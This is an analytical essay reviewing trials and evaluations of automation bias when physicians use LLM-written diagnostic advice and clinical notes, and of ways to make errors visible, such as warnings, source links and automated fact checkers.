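*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from written vignettes. For each vignette, they could choose to consult a recommendation from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. According to MedPath's *Automation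 Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from, judging the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the single most likely diagnosis, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference in the preprint was 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

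These averages probably understate the effect of the wrong advice, because they include the three vignettes on which both groups had unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice must have scored about 62% for the top diagnosis on the other three, nearly 29 points below the other group. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the gap on those three vignettes would be about 41 points among those who did consult it. The averages can't confirm either assumption, but the calculations show how large an effect could lie behind a 14-point difference.

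The two outcomes also overlap more than their names suggest. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's April 2025 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, gives two points for the best top diagnosis, while the MedPath record gives 18. If graders gave one point for the supporting findings and one for the opposing findings of each diagnosis, the maximum was 30, so the top diagnosis made up 60% of the "reasoning" score. In that case, the two groups differed by only about 7 points, before adjustment, on the rest of the score.

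The trial was small. Because the researchers put errors into half of the flawed group's vignettes, it does not measure how often ChatGPT gives bad advice. It also can't show whether the training worked, since there was no untrained group. It does show that trained doctors who are free to ignore the advice can still do much worse when it is wrong, which is a useful warning to hospitals that hope a course will solve the problem.

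### Would any wrong advice do the same?

The researchers attribute the result to automation bias, while NEJM Clinician introduces it as a "fluency trap". Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that the result looks like the ordinary effect of inaccurate information. In their view, the doctors did worse because half the advice they received was wrong, and it may have made no difference that the advice came from a machine.

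The trial can't rule this out, because only the accuracy of the advice varied between the groups. Every participant could consult the same model, knew the advice came from ChatGPT, and was free to ignore it. All the explanations predict worse answers after worse advice. The researchers also treated the gap in scores as the measurement, with larger differences indicating "stronger automation bias", according to the MedPath record. But their scoring rewards good answers and doesn't record whether a physician checked anything.

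Two additional groups would have helped. The first is physicians with no advice, who would show whether the flawed recommendations did harm or just failed to help. If physicians working alone would have scored 62% for the top diagnosis on the three altered vignettes, the wrong advice did no harm on average, and the whole gap was the benefit of correct advice to the other group. If they would have scored 80%, the wrong advice lowered scores by 18 points.

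Other trials have included a group of physicians without a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who had a model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial that tested whether access to a model improves the reasoning of 60 physicians with AI training. Scores from either trial would be a poor substitute for the group missing from the Lahore study, because the doctors were different. Still, the Lahore advice plausibly did harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below the level they reached without it.

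The other missing group would have received the same errors with a person, such as a senior consultant, named as the source. If those physicians did just as badly, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. Indirect evidence suggests that doctors can give in to a suggestion for reasons unrelated to machines. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis*, a review of Alzheimer's diagnosis, describes research in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones. According to the review, they may favour information that confirms what they already believe, which could also happen with a colleague's suggestion. In the same research, the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions made no difference, so an early bad suggestion didn't make them warier of later ones.

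The Lahore researchers can reasonably answer that their physicians had other sources and a fair amount of time, and that a trained doctor should have been able to find the errors. Someone who has the means to check and doesn't use them fits Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias, even if a consultant could have fooled them too. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the term means relying too much on something that happens to be a machine, or relying on it because it is a machine.

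Even the broader meaning requires evidence that the advice replaced the physicians' own checking. Lyell and colleagues point out that, in some studies, people followed a wrong instruction after looking at all the information they needed to reject it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Some of the Lahore physicians may have carefully compared ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis with the vignette and still found it convincing. A log of what they opened, and for how long, would have helped tell these cases apart.

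On the evidence so far, the objection is right that the trial established only that wrong advice produces worse answers than right advice. The machine's authority or its prose may still have affected the answers.

### A study to separate the explanations

To separate the effect of fluent prose from deference to a machine, researchers could write several discharge summaries with planted errors, each in two styles, polished prose and plain, clipped notes. Both versions would have the same errors, facts, headings and degree of certainty. The researchers would tell some reviewers that an AI wrote the text and others that a physician did, which makes four conditions. Every reviewer would have the chart and the same amount of time, and the researchers would measure the share of planted errors they caught.

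The table uses invented detection rates to show the pattern that each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Plain, "physician" | Plain, "AI" | Polished, "physician" | Polished, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 60% | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Deference to machines | 60% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| Both, adding up | 60% | 45% | 45% | 30% |
| Bad information or anchoring | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If polish made errors harder to catch, reviewers would miss more of them in the polished versions under either label. If deference to machines were the cause, they would miss more under the AI label, whatever the style. Polish could also matter only under the AI label, if reviewers take smooth writing as a sign that the software works well. The AI label could even raise detection, because some clinicians distrust these tools. And if some reviewers defer to AI while others are suspicious of it, the label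 could show no average effect even though it changed how nearly everyone read.

As the bottom row shows, the design cannot distinguish bad information from anchoring. Both predict four equal rates, because every reviewer starts from a draft with the same errors. To separate them, researchers would need a fifth group that writes a summary from the chart before seeing the draft. If anchoring is the cause, this group should catch more errors, particularly where the doctor has to make a judgement, such as choosing a dose. But the group could also catch more errors because writing a summary makes people read the chart, so the other groups should have to read it for just as long.

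Researchers should also count the correct statements that reviewers wrongly change, and ask reviewers afterwards who they think wrote the text. Raters in Shemtob and colleagues' study usually guessed this correctly, so reviewers may not believe that a doctor in a busy ward wrote the polished version.

The study would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of planted errors caught, researchers need about 170 chances to catch an error in each half of the study, or 340 in total. Forty-four doctors with eight errors each would just reach that number, but judgements by the same doctor aren't independent, so the real requirement is higher. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 3,060 chances in total. A small study that found no effect of polish could therefore have missed one that matters across millions of notes.

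Existing studies cover only parts of this design. The Lahore, mammogram and radiology experiments told clinicians that the advice came from AI, and none gave them the same wrong advice under a colleague's name. A later trial of warnings used the same six-vignette format with 72 physicians, but every physician could see AI advice. The residents at NYU didn't know which texts a model had written, but those texts differed from the physicians' in far more than style. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it "a plausible concern" that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, and says none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

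### From diagnostic advice to clinical notes

Lyell and Coiera associate automation bias with answers that are hard to check. A doctor can check "digoxin 250 micrograms" in a discharge summary against the chart, but has to judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits the patient's symptoms, and there may be no document to settle the matter. Automation bias should therefore be weaker for a wrong dose than for a wrong diagnosis, and stronger for a fabricated appointment, though nobody appears to have tested this on notes.

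Reviewers can miss errors even when they have a source to check against. The students in the prescribing experiment could open a drug reference with a click and were told to use it, but they still missed 77.8% of the dangerous prescriptions when the alerts were wrong. Practising doctors might do better, although they would have less time and more alerts.

Machine readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs) are a closer match, because the doctor has both the machine's text and the heart tracing it describes. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study in which clinicians accepted about a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Doctors evidently rejected most of the wrong readings, but in 10% of cases the wrong diagnosis led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.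 Reading an ECG takes skill, so a doctor who accepted the machine's version may have checked the tracing and misread it too.

None of this gives a detection rate for errors in notes. The 14-point difference in Lahore is in marks for diagnosis, and a hospital can't use it to estimate how many wrong doses doctors sign. The result applies more directly to the parts of a document that give advice, such as the plan in a visit note or a reply to a patient, because there the doctor has to judge a recommendation, as the Lahore physicians did, and the chart may not contain the answer.

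The prescribing experiment may be more relevant to omissions. A draft that leaves out an allergy is somewhat like an alert system that fails to flag a dangerous drug, and students were less likely to notice such a drug when the system missed it than when they had no alert system. If doctors respond to drafts the same way, they would record fewer of the facts missing from a draft when editing it than when writing the note by hand. The Seoul researchers could test this on the edited notes they already have.

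## Why a preference win may not mean safer text

Raters may prefer a summary that contains errors because they missed the errors, or because they noticed them and still liked the summary better. Fluent prose could contribute in either case, by making errors harder to notice or easier to accept. Missed errors make the error count too low, while errors that raters notice and accept are counted but don't stop the summary from being preferred. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they ask raters to list errors as well as choose a summary.

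### Errors that raters notice and accept

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study from the University of California, San Francisco, covers both reviewers' preferences and the errors they found. The researchers randomly selected 100 admissions of three to six days and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of each discharge summary from the patient's notes. Twenty-two attending physicians then compared the AI versions with those written by the patients' own doctors, without knowing which was which.

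Fourteen of the reviewers were hospitalists, who specialise in treating hospital inpatients. Two of them checked each pair of summaries against the full notes, listed the errors and rated the potential harm of each error and of each summary as a whole. The other eight reviewers worked in primary care or skilled nursing facilities, where doctors rely on such summaries. They judged the summaries' quality but did not check them for errors against the notes.

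| Measure | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The model's summaries had 60% more errors and more than twice the harm rating, but the difference in overall quality was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the extra errors were omissions, which averaged 1.75 per summary for the model and 0.86 for the others. Both harm ratings were below 1, the score for mild distress or inconvenience. The average error was about equally harmful in both kinds of summary, so the model's summaries were probably rated more harmful because they had more errors.

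The near-tie in overall quality averages reviewers who searched for errors with reviewers who didn't, so it doesn't clearly show that readability outweighed errors that reviewers had noticed. The hospitalists, who had listed the errors, gave the model's summaries lower scores for quality (3.76 against 4.04). They preferred the physician's version 104 times and the model's 64 times, with no preference 32 times. The nursing-facility doctors, who had not looked for errors, scored the model's summaries slightly higher (3.89 against 3.67) and split almost evenly in their preferences, 51 to 52.

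The researchers also conclude that reviewers preferred the two kinds of text equally, but the counts don't really support this. In the 400 judgements, reviewers chose the physician's summary 195 times and the model's 143 times. The reported test (χ² = 5.2, P = .27) matches a test of whether the three types of reviewer differed from one another, which is a separate question. If the judgements were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 studies. Four reviewers judged each pair, so the judgements weren't independent and the evidence is weaker than that, but the physicians' summaries probably had a modest lead.

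So the reviewers who found the errors did hold them against the model. The hospitalists still preferred the model's summary, or had no preference, in 48% of their comparisons. In some of those, the model's summary may have had fewer errors than the physician's.

A study of a commercial scribe more closely fits the idea that a note's strengths can outweigh its errors. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 outpatient visits from Suki, a scribe company with which some of the authors are affiliated. For each visit, Suki's software wrote one note and a specialist who had not been there wrote another. Two clinicians compared the notes without knowing which was which, and could consult the recording and transcript. They marked hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, and scored the AI notes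 slightly lower for accuracy. Yet they preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%, probably because they found the AI notes more thorough and better organised.

That preference was 89 votes to 74, which could be chance. It also varied by specialty, with both reviewers in obstetrics and gynaecology strongly preferring the physician's notes and both in cardiology preferring the software's. In each specialty, a single physician wrote all the human notes, so the result partly reflects how well five physicians write. The totals also don't show whether a reviewer who marked a hallucination in a note went on to prefer that note.

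A reviewer who preferred a note with an error wasn't necessarily wrong. A full account of the visit with a trivial invented detail may be more useful to the next doctor than an accurate note that leaves out half the visit. Whether the preference was reasonable depends on what the error was, which a tally of preferences doesn't record.

### What a total score hides

Many studies add up scores for several qualities, which builds a trade between errors and readability into the arithmetic. At NYU, Small and colleagues had attending physicians compare edited hospital courses on four qualities. These are the average differences, with positive numbers favouring the versions based on the model's drafts:

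| Quality | Difference |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +3.00 |
| Conciseness | −1.02 |
| Cohesion | +0.70 |
| Freedom from fabrication | −0.98 |
| Total | +1.70 |

The total slightly favours the model, and the difference could easily be chance (P = .46). But that total weights all four qualities equally. If fabrication counts *w* times as much as each of the other qualities, the total becomes:

3.00 − 1.02 + 0.70 − 0.98*w* = 2.68 − 0.98*w*

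The total reaches zero when *w* is about 2.7. If fabrication counts five times as much as the others, the total is −2.22, in favour of the physicians' versions. The result depends on a judgement about the relative importance of errors, so the calculation doesn't show that the physicians' versions were better overall. Weighting the errors equally is also such a judgement, though no one has to defend it.

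Choosing a better weight is hard because studies disagree about whether hallucinations or omissions are more harmful. In the Tortus study of visit notes, a hallucination was about 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be major. Applying that ratio to the NYU scores brings the total almost to zero, at +0.1. But the San Francisco hospitalists gave the model's hallucinations an average harm score of 1.00 and its omissions 1.65, making a hallucination only about 0.6 times as harmful. With that weight, the NYU total rises to +2.1. Both ratios are rough guides at best, because they compare individual errors and the NYU scores compare general impressions. Still, a hospital that relies on a total score is accepting a particular weighting of these errors, probably without knowing it.

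Some leads in total score would hold under almost any reasonable weighting of the items. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in outpatient clinics, AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, although the clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5). Accuracy would have to count about 15 times as much as any other item to cancel the lead. But the study had only 18 pairs of notes, so the accuracy gap comes to three points in total, and those points could include a serious error.

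Equal total scores can also hide summaries that no reviewer would trust. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the Dutch comparison of 292 pairs, both kinds of summary had a median total of 14 out of 15. The model's summaries were much shorter, averaging 124 words against 204, so they scored higher for conciseness and lower for completeness. Both reviewers said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries for routine clinical use, but only 85.3% of the model's. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'. Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and half of these left out the clinical course, which is the main thing a discharge summary should convey.

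Reviewers in the Dutch study reported no hallucinations, but they could not have recognised a plausible one without the full patient record. Some may also have distrusted summaries because the style reminded them of AI, so the trust question isn't a pure measure of safety.

Rating safety separately can keep it from being obscured in an overall score. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, raters gave model-written notes 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and physicians' notes 4.50. The model-written notes also scored lower for readability, so the less readable notes were also rated less safe. But raters can lower a safety score only for dangers they notice.

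### Harm as doctors report it

Doctors who use a drafting tool in practice usually know the patient, so their feedback might reveal more. Stanford researchers collected such feedback on *MedAgentBrief*, a tool based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over ten weeks from August 2025, the tool read all the signed physician notes for patients on one unit, drafted their hospital courses overnight and emailed the drafts to the attending hospitalist with a feedback form. It produced 384 drafts for 11 doctors, who edited 219 and used them in discharge summaries.

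The doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They considered 88 drafts harmless even without editing. They thought 11 could cause mild harm, though they considered it unlikely for nine of these, and rated one as likely to cause moderate harm. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, this last draft mentioned that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the course of treatment was already complete and the oral drugs were to prevent a different problem. Independent reviewers judged that it posed no risk.

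Among the ten doctors who answered surveys before and after the pilot, the average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.2. Their ratings of mental workload also fell, but that drop could be due to chance. The pilot had no comparison group, so something other than the tool may explain part of the change in burnout.

These are good results, but the harm reports depend on what the doctors noticed. A single report of moderate harm could mean that there was one such draft in 100, or that there were ten and the doctors caught only one. Even if the doctors had noticed everything, finding no severe harm in 100 drafts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

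The drafts with feedback were also not a random sample. We can infer from the numbers that doctors commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% (12 of 165) of those they didn't. Some of the unused drafts may have been the worst ones, although doctors could have ignored an email for many other reasons.

The pilot also gives a reason to be careful with self-reports. The doctors believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the time logs showed savings of three minutes at best. Two of the seven doctors with baseline data took longer with it. The researchers suggest that checking a draft felt like less effort than writing one. The logs made it possible to check the doctors' time estimates, but there was no similar record of the errors they missed.

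April Liang, one of the hospitalists, told the university that the drafts were especially useful for complicated patients she had met shortly before discharge. One draft pointed out an anaemia that mattered for the patient's later care. Fuller drafts can help in this way, but a doctor who learns a fact from the draft can't recognise from memory that it's wrong, so errors may be hardest to catch in the cases where the tool is most useful.

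### How an accepted error reaches later summaries

Once a doctor signs a note, it becomes part of the source record for the next document. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when a language model summarises a record that contains an unsupported diagnosis. They used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical care records that predates language models.

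For each admission, Liu and colleagues picked a passage in a note and had a model rephrase it without changing its meaning. They then made a second version in which the model added a diagnosis that was missing from the record, worded as a possibility that nobody had ruled out. Another model wrote a hospital course from each version of the record. If the diagnosis appeared only in the hospital course written from the record with the added diagnosis, they counted it as passed on.

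The main summarising model repeated 24.6% of the diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Across six models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. When the models repeated a diagnosis, they almost always still described it as a possibility rather than a fact.

Ordinary quality scores barely changed when a summary included a false diagnosis. The two models whose summaries of the original records were rated most accurate also passed on the most unsupported diagnoses, while the lowest-rated model passed on the fewest. That may be because better models pick up more of what is in the notes, including the errors.

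The models followed their instructions to write only from the notes and to preserve any uncertainty. A clinician who checked the new summary against the record would find the diagnosis there and have no reason to delete it. The aspirin allergy that Scribe B recorded when the patient's answer was inaudible could spread the same way, because every later summary that repeated it would match the chart.

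The rates are only a rough indication of what happens in hospitals. Liu and colleagues inserted the diagnoses, and no clinician could remove them before another model read the record. The rates dropped to 10.2% and 8.3% when a different model wrote shorter insertions. About 95% of the original insertions used the exact title from a billing code, which is not how doctors usually write.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automated evaluator on 22 of them about whether the inserted diagnosis had carried over. However, he judged only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses to be unsupported. Most of the others were reasonable given the record, so the main rates partly measure how often models repeat reasonable suspicions.

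Seven of the 14 unsupported diagnoses had carried over into the new summaries, and he thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care. This doesn't show how often diagnoses carry over, because the researchers deliberately chose half of the pairs from cases where the evaluator had found the diagnosis in the new summary.

The study also didn't test whether an unsupported diagnosis from a doctor would spread less than one from an AI draft. It probably wouldn't, since there is no obvious reason the summarising model would process it differently. The particular risk with AI drafts is that they may add more unsupported statements to the record, depending on how often clinicians remove them before signing.

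### The case that preferred text is safer

The alternative to an AI draft is a document written by a tired doctor, which is also likely to contain errors. In the San Francisco study, the physicians' summaries averaged 1.82 errors each and contained about as many hallucinations as the model's (0.31 per summary against 0.23). They contained five errors with the potential for permanent harm or worse, against six in the model's. In their discussion, partly reprinted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), the researchers concede that "neither physicians nor LLMs consistently write perfect narratives".

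Model-written text also sometimes wins on accuracy, as it did in the blinded comparison of one-sentence emergency summaries. In *Towards Inpatient Discharge Summary Automation* (2024), hospital faculty scored AI-generated discharge summaries higher than human ones for quality and readability and about the same for factuality and completeness. It is sensible to prefer the more readable of two equally accurate summaries, and clear writing may help the next doctor find the important information.

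The strongest argument concerns omissions. In San Francisco, all five of the most harmful errors in the physicians' summaries were omissions, as were five of the six in the model's. If missing facts cause most of the serious harm, completeness is largely a measure of safety rather than a matter of style that distracts raters from errors. The NYU versions based on the model's drafts gained three points on completeness and lost one on fabrication, so on this view they may well have been safer.

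That argument holds for some systems but not others. At NYU, the model-based texts were more complete than the physicians', but the San Francisco model's summaries were less complete and had about twice as many omissions. A rater can also judge a text complete when a particular allergy is missing. Still, a researcher who counts only fabrications could reject a tool that would have prevented more harm than it caused.

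Hospitals also have to consider summaries that don't get written on time. During the week of the Dutch study, the hospital discharged 1,065 patients, but only 300 had a finalised letter from a physician. Doctors may have finished many of the others later. But a patient's family doctor may need the information within days, and a draft with a small omission could be better than no letter.

Finally, clinicians normally edit drafts, and an edited draft may be better than what either the doctor or the model would write alone. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) report a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*. Eight doctors edited AI drafts of discharge summaries and referrals for six invented eye patients, while nine others wrote the same documents from templates. Ophthalmologists who didn't know which method a doctor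 had used rated the edited drafts higher in most areas of quality, including hallucinations and possible harm, and rated the unedited drafts lowest.

The Kyoto result needs repeating because the department had helped develop the drafting tool and only one ophthalmologist rated the documents for each patient. It is still evidence against the view that drafts generally make documents worse. At NYU, however, more fabrications remained in the edited model drafts than in the edited physician texts. Some of the difference may be because the Kyoto tool extracted specified facts from short fictional records into a template, which leaves less room for fabrication than summarising a whole admission.

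Together, these arguments make it quite plausible that AI-assisted documents are safer than what hospitals have now. But they don't make a preference win good evidence of this, because raters could prefer a safer text for reasons unrelated to its safety.

### Outcomes that would decide the question

Researchers could use existing data to study whether raters accept errors they have noticed. In both the San Francisco and Suki studies, the same reviewers marked errors and stated a preference, so the researchers could check how often a reviewer chose the text in each pair in which they had found more errors, or more harmful ones. If reviewers often did so, readability or completeness is outweighing errors, but if they rarely did, unnoticed errors are the greater worry.

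The most direct measure of safety is the number of serious errors per 100 signed documents, with and without AI drafts. Reviewers would have to check the documents against the chart and, for visit notes, a recording. They would also have to count omissions, fabrications and inaccuracies separately, so that a drop in one doesn't hide a rise in another. If supporters of AI drafts are right, the assisted documents will contain fewer serious errors in total; if sceptics are right, they will contain more, even though raters like them at least as much.

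Serious errors are rare, so such a study has to be large. If 6% of physician-written summaries contained one and AI drafts cut that to 3%, researchers would need about 750 documents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. To detect a fall from 6% to 5%, they would need about 8,200 in each. The 100 pairs in San Francisco were enough to show a difference in the average number of errors, but with only six and five serious errors, either kind of text could still be considerably more dangerous.

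Effects on patients matter even more, but some are easier to link to a document than others. Researchers could count unintended medication changes after discharge, tests ordered because of a false statement, and follow-up that patients missed because the summary didn't mention it. Readmission is easier to count but has many other causes. If 15% of patients normally return to hospital, a study would need about 19,500 patients in each group to detect a fall to 14%.

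Subramanian and Rosner, who also co-wrote the San Francisco study, call for long-term studies at several hospitals, partly because clinicians may begin to copy the AI's errors and biases. Such studies could randomise whole wards, since a doctor who has used drafts for months may write differently without them. They could also track individual false statements through the record and count the later notes that repeat each one before somebody corrects it.

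## Ways of making errors visible

A false statement is easier to remove before a clinician signs the draft than after several later notes have repeated it. The kind of help a clinician needs depends on why they would miss the error. Some clinicians see no reason to doubt the draft, and a warning might give them one. Others want to check it but don't have time to search the chart. When the draft omits something, the clinician has no statement to doubt or check.

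### Warnings

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed their Lahore trial with a test of warnings, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training. Each case came with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation that the physicians could open or ignore, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, and the other group also saw two warnings.

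One warning reminded physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test sets. The other gave a numerical rating of the recommendation they were reading, with a traffic light. According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so only two of the three raters were independent of it.

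Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true gain could therefore be slight or nearly as large as the 14-point loss from flawed advice in the Lahore trial. No comparable trial with practising doctors appears to have tested source links or automated checkers.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations. If the warnings made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the three flawed cases was about 15 points. If red lights also led physicians to reject some good advice and lowered their scores on the sound cases by 4 points, the gain on the flawed ones was about 19. The average also doesn't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light.

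A better score also doesn't show that physicians checked more. A red light partly reveals which advice is bad, so physicians could score higher just by ignoring any advice marked red. That would still be useful, but they would be deferring to the rating instead of the recommendation.

### When the warning is wrong

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. A flawed recommendation that the three models rate at 85% on average gets an orange light, and so does a sound one that they rate at 99%. If two models rate a sound recommendation at 95% and the third rates it at 40%, the average is about 77% and the light turns red. A flawed recommendation could get a green light if all three models rated it highly enough.

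The trial's main result doesn't show what physicians do in these cases. Researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and GPT-5.1 may be better at spotting those than errors it would make itself, so its ratings might be wrong more often in ordinary use.

Experiments with other kinds of cue suggest that a wrong rating could do harm. In the mammogram study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists at every level of experience did much worse after a wrong suggestion. A rating that wrongly marks text as reliable might be as persuasive.

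The experiment on electronic prescribing gives some idea of how many wrong alerts a hospital could tolerate. If the students' error rates stayed the same whatever the mix of alerts, they would miss fewer dangers than without alerts as long as fewer than about 59% of cases had wrong alerts. But they would leave out more safe drugs than without alerts once more than about 4% of cases had wrong ones. A trial of a warning system therefore has to count both kinds of mistake.

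### Links to the source

After its study of hospital courses, NYU Langone began linking every fact in an AI-generated summary to the original clinical note so that clinicians can check it quickly, according to Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

Links to source notes are most useful for catching inaccuracies. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which collected comments from ten physicians, describes an AI summary that called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, "severe" when it was "moderate". The error could change the patient's treatment, and it is easy to miss because the sentence reads naturally with either word. A reader who opened the linked note would see the difference at once.

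Links can also expose fabrications, since an invented statement has no source. A missing link is a warning, but the software may instead link to a passage that is merely related. The rheumatology appointment that GPT-4 invented could have been linked to a real note about joint pain, and a reviewer who saw the link but didn't open it might have become more confident that the appointment was real.

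*VERGE* (2026) describes software that extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes and quotes the evidence for each. The most common error the software's checking step caught was a genuine quotation applied to the wrong finding. A hospital would miss such errors if it tested only whether the links in AI-written text led to real passages in the source notes.

Links to the source don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link. They also can't reveal errors in the source itself, such as an unsupported diagnosis in an earlier note.

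In the Stanford pilot, each statement in the *MedAgentBrief* drafts linked to its source note. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the doctors never reported a citation error. That is encouraging, although doctors who never opened the links wouldn't have found any.

Some of the omissions the same doctors reported were events that happened after the software wrote its overnight draft, and others were laboratory or pathology results stored outside the notes. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* adds that some drafts did not fully convey doctors' uncertainty about a diagnosis. The Stanford researchers say that doctors could identify the omissions on review, but doctors could report only the omissions they had noticed.

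Even good source links take time to use. Suppose a hospital course contains 30 factual statements and a doctor needs 10 seconds to open and read each source. Checking them all would take five minutes, but the NYU residents had three minutes to edit the whole text. A busy doctor will probably check the doses and skip the history.

Becker's does not report any test of whether the links help clinicians catch errors. NYU plans a randomised trial that will turn the summary tool on for some clinicians and compare their note quality and time spent with those of clinicians without it. If everyone with the tool also has the links, the trial will not show the effect of the links.

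### Automated checkers

Software could also check the text. HLTH (2026) describes VeriFact, which splits a text into separate claims and labels each as supported or unsupported by the patient's record. On more than 13,000 statements about 100 patients, its labels matched clinicians' judgements 93.2% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. The 93.2% doesn't measure how many errors VeriFact detects, because if nine statements in ten were supported, a checker that approved everything would agree with clinicians about 90% of the time. VeriFact's developers say it could help clinicians verify drafts, but agreement with clinicians doesn't show that it improves the notes they sign.

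VeriFact checks the statements in a draft, so it isn't designed to find omissions. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from facts that a good summary must contain. For each of 30 Stanford inpatients, one or more senior physicians read the original discharge summary and chose three key facts, such as a new diagnosis or a change in treatment. A language model could suggest facts, which the physicians were free to edit or discard. Ten models then voted on whether an AI-written summary included each fact and, separately, whether anything in it contradicted the fact.

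Seven physicians also judged whether the facts were present, and their majority verdict served as the reference. The models' vote agreed with the reference at a Cohen's kappa of 81%, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 100% when agreement is perfect. Individual physicians agreed with the majority of the other six at an average kappa of 67%. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1 to 29 points), but the result supports the claim that the models judged the facts about as well as one physician.

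The method can also catch subtle distortions. One summary said that a patient had started the blood thinner apixaban, but doctors had actually switched the patient to it from another drug, fondaparinux. The models flagged the contradiction. The switch matters because the next doctor may need to know why doctors stopped the first drug.

Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect the omission of a fact that nobody specified, and three facts are very few for a hospital stay. The physicians also took the facts from the original discharge summary, so anything its author forgot was unlikely to be included.

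The team has proposed using the method on live drafts. The treating doctor would name a few critical facts, and the models would check the draft against them. Doctors who did this before reading the draft would have to decide for themselves what mattered, which might reduce anchoring as well as catch omissions. Naming the facts would also take some of the time the draft is supposed to save.

### Why models miss what is absent

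A hospital might ask a model whether anything is missing from a note instead of using the doctor's list. Fox and colleagues tested this approach in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the rest. Models then compared each note with the transcript of the consultation.

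They tried eight ways of asking the models. When the error was an addition or alteration, the models ranked the faulty note below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Telling the models to check for completeness as well as accuracy made them flag more of the incomplete notes but also more of the complete ones, much as the lenient instruction did in the team's audit of scribes.

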